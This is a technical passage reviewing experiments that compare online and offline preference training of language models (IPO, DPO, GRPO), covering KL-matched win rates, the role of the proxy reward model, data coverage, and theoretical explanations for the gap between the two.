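The experiment used four datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, in which people vote between two chatbots' answers. Online and offline training both used only the gold model's labels, so disagreements between the annotators and the gold model could not favour either.

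The starting policy was trained by supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair, pooled across all four datasets, so it learned to imitate losing responses as well as winning ones. The aim was for it to write reasonable responses similar to those in the data. Training on both responses probably helped offline training, because the stored responses resembled the policy's own samples at the first update.

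Both sides used the IPO loss, offline on the relabelled pairs and online on fresh responses ranked by the proxy.

Online training can readily exploit flaws in a proxy preference model. Such a model may favour whichever of two responses it reads first. Shuffling the order during the proxy's training reduced this bias but didn't remove it, and the policy learned to exploit what was left. Tang and colleagues therefore ran the model on each pair in both orders and took the sign of the difference.

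The default settings were 4,000 steps of 32 pairs, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Online training used only these. The offline sweep also included learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, as well as the larger values of $\beta$ and the longer runs already mentioned, which allows up to 18 combinations.

Each win rate came from 2,048 prompts and was measured against the baseline policy, which was trained online on the gold model's own labels. A win rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

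### More reward at the same KL, and a higher peak

The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, for both online and offline training. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL.

On all four tasks, the best online policy also had a higher win rate than any offline policy, whatever its KL. The difference was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chat Arena. The paper shows these results in charts without stating the peak win rates, so it doesn't give the exact size of the difference.

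Neither result implies the other. Suppose two methods both peak at a win rate of 40%, one at 5 nats and the other at 20. The first uses its KL budget more efficiently, but a developer who doesn't mind drift could get the same quality from either. Here, online training peaked higher, and offline training did not match the best online policy at any KL in the sweep.

Tang and colleagues call the gap across the four datasets statistically significant but do not describe a test. The standard error above covers only the choice of prompts. Results would also vary between random seeds, and each peak is the maximum of many noisy measurements. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks independent, online training would still have the higher peak on all four tasks one time in 16. The clear gaps on summarisation and helpfulness are therefore stronger evidence than the fact that online training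 peaked higher on all four tasks.

### How fair the comparison was

Offline training had the advantage of a wider sweep, which makes its failure to catch up more convincing. However, the online settings came partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on summarisation, one of the two tasks with the largest gaps. Helpfulness had no such tuning and also showed a large gap, so tuning cannot fully explain online training's advantage.

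Online training used much more compute than offline training, although both had the same gold labels. An online run of 4,000 steps needed 256,000 freshly generated responses and 128,000 proxy labels, in addition to the compute used to train the proxy. An offline run generated no responses, and even the longest went through only 640,000 stored pairs, many of them repeatedly. A developer with a fixed compute budget might prefer to train a larger policy offline, but the experiment does not show whether that would be better.

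The choice of baseline may also matter. Online IPO trains a policy to beat its own current responses, and the baseline was an online policy, so the test resembled online training more than offline training. This would probably make little difference if the gold model ranked all responses in one consistent order, but a model that judges pairs may not. A second baseline, such as the stored responses, would have been a useful check.

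All the test prompts came from the training data, so the experiment didn't measure how well either kind of policy handles new prompts. The proxy had learned from comparisons on these same prompts, so it probably ranked new responses to them more accurately than responses to unfamiliar prompts, which could have favoured online training. Offline policies may have benefited too, because they had trained directly on stored responses to the test prompts.

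The models were small even by 2024 standards. Supervised training used target responses of at most 128 tokens, far shorter than many answers from current assistants. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use state-of-the-art models, but the gap remained in a further test with larger policies, covered in the next section.

They also left out PPO, because it is designed to use fresh samples and it isn't clear how to run its loss offline. They expected DPO to behave like IPO because the two had shown similar trade-offs between KL and performance in their earlier work. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of the source of responses under IPO, but only indirect evidence about whether PPO is better than DPO.

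### Other comparisons, mostly without equal KL

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO, when implemented well, did better than DPO. They did not compare the two methods at equal KL. The methods also differed in their loss, their use of a reward model and the source of their responses, so the comparison cannot show how much of PPO's lead came from fresh samples.

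Later papers often take an online advantage as their starting point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several papers, including Xu and colleagues, which suggest that online training often gives better results, but it argues that offline methods still deserve study. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) accepts the gap that Tang and colleagues found and proposes that poor regularisation on off-policy data causes it. These citations are not new measurements, so the number of papers that mention the online advantage overstates how often anyone has tested it at equal KL.

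Online training's advantage should shrink when the reward model gives its highest scores to responses like those already in the dataset, because the policy then has little to gain by exploring. Tang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tajwar and colleagues, who found that online training has no clear lead in this case. This could be why the peaks were closer on harmlessness and Chat Arena, but Tang and colleagues did not investigate it.

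Sun and colleagues came close to a matched comparison by also training their model with DPO for the same 400 iterations as the three online algorithms. Near the end of training, KL from the reference policy averaged 0.079 nats for DPO, 0.434 for PPO and 0.778 for GRPO. They report reward scores for the online policies but not for DPO, on the grounds that an offline method has no online reward signal.

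Scoring samples from the trained DPO policy with the reward model would have put all four methods on the same chart, but the KL budgets would still have been far apart. If the KL figures are for whole responses and the rewards are roughly normal, the square-root limit allows a gain of at most 0.4 standard deviations for DPO and 0.93 for PPO. A lower reward for DPO would have been expected simply because it had moved less from the reference policy.

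### Danish, where offline DPO did better

The clearest contrary result comes from *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), a study of preference training across languages. Its main method was offline DPO on a model's own responses. EuroLLM-9B, a European model with 9 billion parameters, generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a separate reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the winner, and the loser was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. This gave a clear contrast without always using the worst response.

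The researchers then compared offline DPO with online DPO on Danish. The online version used the same reward model and, because of limited compute, generated 16 responses at a time. On seven Danish test sets, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more.

In some respects this is a better test than the one at Google DeepMind. The policy was about twelve times as large. The final scores came from tasks with known answers, including reading comprehension and questions about Danish idioms, so errors shared by the reward model and the judge could not inflate them. The offline lead also lasted over many steps, so it did not depend on a single checkpoint.

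Zhang and colleagues blame a feedback loop. In online training, the policy keeps optimising against the reward model's scores for its own changing responses, which amplifies the reward model's biases. In their offline method, the reward model scores a fixed set of responses once, before the policy changes. This explanation is plausible, because Tang and colleagues found that their proxy became less accurate as the online policy drifted away from the original data.

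The Danish results do not test this explanation, however, because they include only task scores, not the KL or the reward model's scores during training. If the policy was exploiting the reward model, its reward should have risen while its task scores fell. Online DPO's task scores ended roughly where they began, which could equally mean that the policy learned very little.

The study says that online DPO does worse when the reward model is "external" to the policy. An external reward model cannot be a sufficient explanation, because the proxy at Google DeepMind was also a separate network and online training did better there. A more likely explanation is how well each reward model suited its task. The DeepMind proxy had learned from comparisons on the same prompts, labelled by the same gold model that later judged the results. The reward model in the Danish test was built on a multilingual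 model but had learned only from English preferences. It averaged 88.2% accuracy on a benchmark covering 23 languages, but the researchers did not measure how well it ranked Danish responses. A higher score from a preference model also does not guarantee better knowledge of idioms.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Pan and colleagues (2025) that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses. Unlike the feedback loop, this explanation does not require amplified bias. Some of Zhang and colleagues' own data loosely agree with it. When they fine-tuned the same model on only the highest-scoring Danish responses, the average rose by 0.1 points, much like the flat online result. However, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses in all seven languages together raised the Danish average by 1.3 points.

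The smaller number of samples could also have limited online DPO. If reward scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 responses is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is only 1.8 above. Offline training therefore started with better winning responses. This reverses the imbalance in the DeepMind experiment, where online training had far more labelled responses.

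Noise could also explain the difference of 0.4 to 0.8 points between the methods. If each test is treated as an accuracy of about 65%, the number of questions alone gives the seven-test average a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Testing both methods on the same questions cancels part of this error, but the difference is still small. Elsewhere in the paper, offline DPO on Danish gains 1.0 points instead of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method with a reduced number of samples.

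Even at face value, the result does not favour data from other sources, because all the offline pairs came from the policy's own starting point. One pass through 20,000 prompts in batches of 64 takes only about 313 updates, so the pairs may have stayed close to what the policy would have generated throughout training, which would leave fresh sampling little to improve. Replacing them with responses from a different 3-billion-parameter model mostly made the gains smaller, but Danish, with training on all languages, gained 1.7 points from the other model's responses and 1.1 from EuroLLM's own.

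### Audio settings, where offline DPO broke the format

Online training had a large advantage in a task with a strict output format. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of numbers that control a loudspeaker's sound. Their reward came from about 90,000 listener reactions, which they used to estimate how likely people are to accept each pair of numbers for a given request.

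The experiment compared offline DPO with online GRPO. The GRPO reward was −1, the lowest possible, for any output in the wrong format. The table shows how often each trained model gave a valid pair of numbers for a type of request held out from training.

| $\beta$ | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
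| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues explain the failures in the same way as the previous section's example, with malformed text in place of response C. GRPO soon generates such text and penalises it. The reward here also scores every malformed output correctly, whereas a learned proxy might score an unfamiliar response wrongly. This makes the task unusually favourable to online training.

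A low $\beta$ only partly explains the failures to keep to the format. The smaller model kept to the format more often as $\beta$ rose, but the larger model's rate fell from 69% to 10% between $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. The $\beta = 0$ row is doubtful evidence about DPO. At that value the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \ln 2$ whatever the policy does, so it has no gradient and training should leave the model unchanged.

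If the software applied the formula as printed, the 0% in that row describes the untrained models. They might have failed because training used a short prompt; with a longer prompt full of guidance, they gave valid output 54% and 100% of the time. On this reading, DPO partly taught the smaller model a format it did not follow before, and the "format collapse" in the paper is partly a failure to learn. Stylianou and colleagues also note that a very large $\beta$ can make it harder for a model to follow the format, which would make sense if the reference policy did not follow it.

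Wrong formats account for only some of DPO's lower quality scores. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, and malformed outputs score 0, so dividing the average score by the share of valid outputs gives the average quality of the valid ones. For the smaller model, this is about 0.66 for DPO and 0.49 for GRPO at $\beta = 0.1$, but 0.41 for DPO and 0.52 for GRPO at $\beta = 0.5$.

The study doesn't report KL, and equal values of $\beta$ don't imply equal KL, because $\beta$ scales the implicit reward in DPO but weights an explicit penalty in GRPO. The GRPO runs took about six hours per model, while DPO took one. Fresh sampling did not guarantee valid output. With only two samples per request at $\beta = 0.5$, GRPO brought the smaller model to 81%, the same as DPO.

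Another experiment suggests that the starting policy matters a great deal. Stylianou and colleagues first trained the larger model with GRPO, used the trained model to generate a fixed set of pairs, and then ran offline DPO from that point with $\beta = 1$. In four of five configurations the model still gave valid output every time, and in the fifth it did so 78% of the time. The same loss and $\beta$ had given valid output only 10% of the time when training started from the original model.

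## Testing explanations for the online advantage

Tang and colleagues tested five possible reasons why online training outperformed offline training in their experiment. Online data might cover more responses, or better ones. The proxy might judge responses more accurately than an offline policy. A loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses might work poorly in offline training, or the policies might be too small. The researchers usually tested an explanation by changing one part of the experiment.

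### Training offline on an online run's data

An online run of 4,000 steps generates 128,000 pairs, many of them unlike anything in the original dataset. If online training does better because its data cover more responses, offline training on the same pairs should do just as well. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run with the proxy's label, shuffled the pairs and trained policies on them offline.

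The shuffling is essential, because the same data in their original order would reproduce the online run. In simplified form, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t;\,B_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. The online loss treats the sampled responses as given data, so the gradient is the same whether the policy has just written them or the program reads them from a file. Both runs start from the reference policy. The same first batch therefore gives the same parameters after one step, the same second batch gives the same parameters after two, and so on to the end.

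The researchers checked that this holds in practice. Statistics such as the loss agreed to within about 0.1% for most of training, then drifted apart, probably because of numerical randomness in the hardware. The final policies performed about equally well. But losing one or two batches, or splitting the same text into different tokens, was enough to make the learning curves diverge.

Offline training improved little with the shuffled data, and most of the gap to online training remained, except on Chat Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. The online run used the same responses and labels as the shuffled data, so neither can explain the remaining gap. The comparison with ordinary offline training is harder to interpret. The shuffled data had the proxy's labels, while ordinary offline training used the gold model's, so worse labels may have hidden some benefit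 from wider coverage.

A little shuffling left the trade-off between KL and win rate about the same, but more shuffling made it much worse. The data therefore do not have to come from exactly the current policy. This is compatible with the sensitivity to missing batches, since two runs can follow different paths and still perform equally well.

The idea for the test came from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The two agents in each pair started with different random weights and learned from the same batches in the same order, but only the active agent chose the actions during data collection. The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations,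 averaged over 57 games.

In a harsher version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent, and the active agent then stopped learning but kept playing. The copy's scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though its data came from a policy identical to its own starting point. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the main problem was wrong extrapolation to actions that were rare in the data. Bootstrapping, in which an agent trains towards its own estimates of future reward, can amplify errors in those estimates, but the passive agent still did badly when it received the active agent's targets. IPO does not use bootstrapping, so this result makes it less surprising that a similar gap appears in language models.

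The shuffled data cover the responses that the online policy gave during its training, but the offline learner's policy changes in a different way. If the learner starts to favour a response that the online policy never gave, no stored pair can correct it. The test therefore counts against the idea that a wide collection of responses is enough, but it doesn't show that coverage of the learner's own responses is unimportant. That coverage changes during training, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that on-policy updates improve it.

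### Better responses in both places

Offline training may suffer because mediocre policies generated its data. This could also explain the disappointing result with shuffled data, since shuffling moves some of the online run's weak early responses to the end of training. To test the idea, Tang and colleagues generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. They labelled the pairs with the gold model and trained a new policy on them offline for 20,000 steps, trying several learning rates.

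The new policy became slightly better than the reference policy, but its win rate stayed low. This conflicts with theory. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the data. If $\mu$ gives every possible response some probability (full support), the exact solution of offline IPO is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\beta\big)$$

where $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that the trained policy should improve on $\mu$. That goes a little too far, because the KL penalty holds the policy near the reference policy, which may be much worse than $\mu$. But here the formula does predict roughly a draw. A converged online IPO policy is the best reply to itself, so it satisfies this equation with $\mu$ on both sides, and offline training on its samples with the same $\beta$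 should reproduce it. The online run may not have fully converged, and its labels came from the proxy instead of the gold model, but neither seems enough to explain such a low win rate.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the assumption of full support fails, and a small example shows how it could. Suppose the reference policy gives response A 90% of the time, and B and C 5% each, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 1 respectively. A strong policy gives only B and C, half the time each, so its average reward is 1.5. A dataset of its responses contains only the judgement that B beats C. If each response has its own independent logit, training the reference policy on this dataset until B is three times as likely as C gives probabilities of 89%, 9% and 3%. The average reward rises only from 0.15 to 0.20, because the policy learns to prefer B to C but still usually gives A, which the dataset never compares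 with either.

Better data brought large benefits in other experiments. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model offline on responses that a reward model had sorted into five levels of quality. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline and adjusts for length. On their larger dataset, the model had a win rate of 12.7% before preference training. When the worst response was always the loser, using better winners raised the win rate after training from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the winner, the choice of loser mattered much less, and the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

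The difference in quality between the winning and losing responses doesn't explain why better winners help. Pan and colleagues kept that difference roughly constant, and better winners still added 7 to 9 points. When they kept the winners fixed and changed only the losers, a larger difference added about 1 point.

Quality therefore matters, at least for DPO with a larger model. The two results are compatible if better responses help among datasets that are about equally far from the policy, but can't make up for a dataset being much further away. Pan and colleagues did not measure that distance or the KL of their trained models, so this explanation is untested. Tang and colleagues show only that high quality is not sufficient.

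### Better classifiers that write worse answers

A policy can also act as a classifier. Given two responses, it picks the one with the higher log ratio to the reference policy, which the sign of $h_\theta$ indicates. Offline training directly improves this classification on the stored pairs. Online training uses a separate proxy to compare responses, and its advantage might come from the proxy being a better classifier.

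The proxies were indeed more accurate than the policies. Proxies reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies reached 60% to 70% on the stored pairs and online policies slightly below 50%. Each policy's accuracy was measured on 256 sampled pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the online policies were close to chance. The proxy was also generally more accurate than policies of the same size on pairs from an online run.

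Tang and colleagues suggest that classification is harder for a policy because it must compare responses using the probabilities it assigns to whole responses, whereas their preference model reads both responses together. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, isolated the effect of using probabilities by training implicit and ordinary reward models from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The implicit models depended more on the exact tokens in a response, so raising the reward of one response could leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. They were less accurate than the ordinary models on paraphrased and translated responses, but at least as accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code. In online training, new responses to familiar prompts often express similar content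 in different words, so a separate proxy has an advantage in scoring them.

However, better classification of the stored pairs did not lead to a higher win rate. Online policies classified those pairs less accurately than offline policies but wrote better responses. Among the offline checkpoints, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

That last finding is weak evidence because it comes from a single run per task with the default settings, and over-optimisation alone could produce it. If accuracy keeps rising while the win rate rises and then falls, the overall correlation can be near zero even though the two rise together at first. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found this pattern when training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. While the model was close to its starting point, win rate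 rose with ranking accuracy, the share of stored pairs in which the model gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

Ranking accuracy is a stricter test than the sign of $h_\theta$, which explains how a policy can classify well and still write poor responses. Suppose the reference policy makes the loser $e^{20}$ times as probable as the winner, which can easily happen if the winner is longer. If training raises $h_\theta$ from 0 to 2, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still makes the loser $e^{18}$ times as probable. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.60. It would have to fall to 0.13 before the winner became as probable as the loser. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs when the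 held-out loss was lowest.

In an extreme case, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. Its implicit reward distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but the model generated no valid routes. They prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin of $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When $\delta = \beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly would still almost never do so.

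Tang and colleagues also measured the probability of the stored winners during training. It fell under every method, and by far the most under offline training. A preference loss therefore doesn't work simply as fine-tuning that makes the stored winners more likely. As explained earlier, the fall alone is not a sign of failure.

A further test measured how well policies could classify their own samples. An exact solution of the KL-penalised problem would do this perfectly if preferences followed Bradley-Terry, because its log ratios would rise with quality. None of the trained policies, including the online ones, did significantly better than guessing, so a higher log ratio did not indicate a better response among a policy's own samples. This suggests that even online training uses much of its KL budget on changes that do not improve the gold reward.

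These tests show that improving an offline policy's accuracy on stored pairs is unlikely to close the gap. They do not rule out a role for the proxy's accuracy, because nobody varied it. One could test this by running online training with a proxy no more accurate than the offline policy, or with the offline policy's implicit reward as the proxy. If the advantage disappeared, the proxy's greater accuracy would be part of the explanation.

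### Imitating the better of two responses

IPO pushes the loser down as well as the winner up, and the collapse in the probability of stored winners suggests that this may do damage offline. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair, called best-of-2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bo2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

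(The paper prints it without the minus sign, which would train the policy to avoid winners.)

Online, this changes less than one might expect. When both responses come from the current policy, their gradients average to zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big] = 0$$

When both responses in a pair are sampled from the current policy, pushing losers down has the same average effect as pushing winners up. Early in an online run, when all pairs have similar weights, IPO and best-of-2 therefore move the policy in the same average direction, and the push against losers mainly reduces noise. Offline, the stored responses are not samples from the current policy, so the two pushes no longer have the same average effect, and IPO and best-of-2 can lead to very different policies.

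The results appear to cover three of the four tasks. On two of them, online training still had a better trade-off between reward and KL than offline training, so training against the losing responses cannot be the whole cause of the gap. On Chat Arena, offline training did as well as online training, and slightly better at high KL, so imitating the winning responses in the dataset may be enough for that task.

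Shuffled online data had helped little with IPO, but with best-of-2 they gave nearly the same trade-off as online training over the range of KL that the runs reached. A likely reason is that best-of-2 trains the policy to imitate the winners. Its loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of winners in the data, whatever their order, and here the winners were good responses from an online run. IPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so the policy can drift towards responses outside the data. For best-of-2, then, coverage explains most of the online advantage.

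The Danish study cited a theorem by Pan and colleagues that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning. The theorem uses the same cancellation, but it covers the special case where a fixed, high-quality source supplies the winners and the current policy supplies only the losers. The push against losers then averages to roughly zero when $\beta$ is small, leaving imitation of the winners with a KL penalty. In Pan and colleagues' tests, this version of DPO reached win rates of 37.6% and 19.0% on two datasets, compared with 35.8% and 18.7% for plain fine-tuning on the same winners. In ordinary online DPO, the loser is a fresh response that a judge has marked as worse than another fresh response, so the push against it does not average to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why online DPO made so little progress in Danish.

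### Larger policies

Larger networks often generalise better from the same data, so the gap might disappear as policies get larger. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, but kept the proxy at 770 million. For each method and size, they took the 90th percentile of the win rates and divided it by the online figure.

The results again seem to cover three tasks. On two of them, larger policies greatly reduced the gap between online training and offline training on shuffled online data. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training also narrowed, but more slowly, and it had not closed at 11 billion parameters. The pattern on Chat Arena was unclear. Three policy sizes are too few to show whether the gap would disappear or level off.

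The gap may have narrowed partly because the proxy stayed the same size. The implicit reward model grew with the offline policy, whereas the larger online policies still relied on the same small proxy. Tang and colleagues expect that a larger proxy would improve the online results and widen the gap again. A developer able to train an 11-billion-parameter policy would probably not pair it with a proxy one fourteenth of its size. However, a larger proxy would increase the compute needed for online training.

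The researchers also used smaller batches and fewer steps in the larger runs to save compute, and the 11-billion-parameter model saw only about half of the supervised data before preference training began. The experiment shows that size alone did not remove the gap within this range, but these training differences make it weaker evidence of how quickly the gap shrinks with size.

### Pairs that include the starting policy's responses

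Tang and colleagues then looked for a change to the offline data that would help. They compared four sets of response pairs, all labelled by the gold model. The first was the original dataset, whose responses resemble the reference policy's because that policy had trained on them. The second paired a response from the reference policy with one from the online policy at step 800. The third paired responses from the online policy at steps 800 and 4,000, and the fourth was the dataset with both responses from step 4,000.

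Offline training did best with the original data and with pairs that included a response from the reference policy, and neither was consistently better. Pairs with one response from step 800 and one from step 4,000 gave worse results, though they offered a similar contrast between an earlier and a later policy and their responses were probably better than those in the reference-policy pairs. They did no better than pairs with both responses from step 4,000. A large difference between two responses thus seems to help little when both are unlike what the policy would write.

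The earlier example with A, B and C suggests why. If the data compare A with B instead of B with C, training until the gap is the same size lowers the probability of A from 90% to 79%. The average reward rises from 0.15 to 0.34, compared with 0.20 when the data compare B with C, because the update acts on the response that the policy gives most often. Responses from the reference policy best match the policy's common responses at the start, before the policy has moved far, so training on them resembles the first stage of an online run.

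Other properties of preference data can matter more than its closeness to the policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either stored pairs or pairs that each model had generated at the start of the round. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table shows the change in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points. The second-round columns start from the model that had used stored pairs in the first round.

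| Model | Win rate before training | Round 1, stored pairs | Round 1, own pairs | Round 2, stored pairs | Round 2, own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three models, always gained more from its own responses than from stored pairs. Zephyr gained more from stored pairs at first, but after one round of training on them it gained far more from its own responses. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored pairs both times, though its changes are so small that they might be noise. Sun, Li and colleagues infer that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits from choosing among its own high-quality responses.

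A simpler reason may be enough to explain Zephyr's results. A weak model learns little about good responses from comparing two poor ones of its own, while a stored response from a stronger model gives it an example of something it would rarely produce. Tang and colleagues would not have seen this effect, because supervised training had already brought their reference policy close to the stored responses. Neither study separates all the possible causes, and the AlpacaEval results do not control for KL.

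Pan and colleagues found that mixing a small share of a model's own responses into a stored dataset helped, mainly when the dataset also contained good responses to learn from. They replaced 10% of the dataset with data that included the model's own responses. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were low-quality. Replacing 20% did no better than replacing 10%.

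### Where coverage still explains the gap

Tang and colleagues conclude that neither coverage nor data quality alone can convincingly explain the online advantage. Their results for IPO with a 770-million-parameter policy are consistent with this conclusion about coverage on three of the four tasks. Their other results are more favourable to the coverage explanation. Training on shuffled online data came close to online training on Chat Arena, nearly matched it under best-of-2, and closed much of the gap for larger policies on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore matter more for current models, which are much larger than those tested, but three model sizes and one small proxy are not enough to extrapolate safely.

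The experiment more consistently supports closeness to the current policy as an explanation. Offline results were better when at least one response in each pair resembled the starting policy's own responses, and online data remained useful after light shuffling but not after heavy shuffling. The Zephyr results add the condition that the policy must already be able to write responses worth preferring.

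Even if coverage explained the whole gap for large models, stored comparisons from other sources might not close it. The shuffled dataset covers the right responses because a policy generated them during online training, so a developer has to complete an online run to get that dataset.

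## Theories of why fresh samples help

Every label in an online run against a fixed proxy comes from a model trained on the stored comparisons. Write $H$ for people's preferences, $D$ for the comparisons, $\hat r$ for the proxy and $L$ for the labels it gives to fresh responses. The labels depend on people's preferences only through the proxy, and the proxy depends on them only through the comparisons. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

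$$I(H;L)\;\le\; I(H;\hat r)\;\le\; I(H;D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training a proxy can lose information about what people want, and sampling from the policy cannot add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from this puzzle and ask what online training gains.

The inequality is not conclusive, because it does not account for how hard the information is to use. It also covers only information from the comparisons, and a proxy that starts from a different pre-trained network than the policy may contain knowledge that the policy lacks.

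### When the two routes must agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training return equally good policies under certain conditions. The main one is that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. Suppose every reward function available to the proxy has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$ that the network can represent. Fitting the proxy and running DPO then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so the best proxy is $\hat r=\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\hat\pi$ is the DPO solution. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for this proxy is

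$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \hat\pi$$

Training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it produces the same policy as offline training. Azar and colleagues proved a similar result assuming that any policy can be represented, whereas this argument also covers networks that can represent only some policies. Swamy and colleagues define the shared class without the reference policy, so their version with a reference policy also requires that the network can represent the best-fitting policies.

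The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, but it assumes exact optimisation. It also guarantees only that both routes have the same set of solutions, so when many policies fit the data equally well, the two routes may still lead to different ones.

### A gap where the theorem predicts none

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons, and the reward model had only one extra layer. Offline and online training both used the DPO loss with the same hyper-parameters. For online training, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair.

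GPT-4o then compared each trained policy's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three random seeds, from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

| Training | 1.4B parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
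| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO started from the supervised policy and took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training does not explain its lead of about 6 points. A proxy trained on the same comparisons also improved a policy that had already learned from those comparisons.

These runs were online only in a limited sense, because the policy generated its summaries once, before the update, and did not sample again as it changed. The advantage therefore doesn't require perfectly fresh responses, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did little harm. Besides coming from a different source, the online pairs probably had better winners than the stored ones, since the best of 25 summaries scores about two standard deviations above the average on the proxy. Pan and colleagues found that better winners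 alone can add several points.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for judging responses can be much simpler than a policy for producing good ones. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every cell.

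A language model faces the same difficulty because it writes one token at a time. The optimal policy from the KL-penalised objective chooses its next token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

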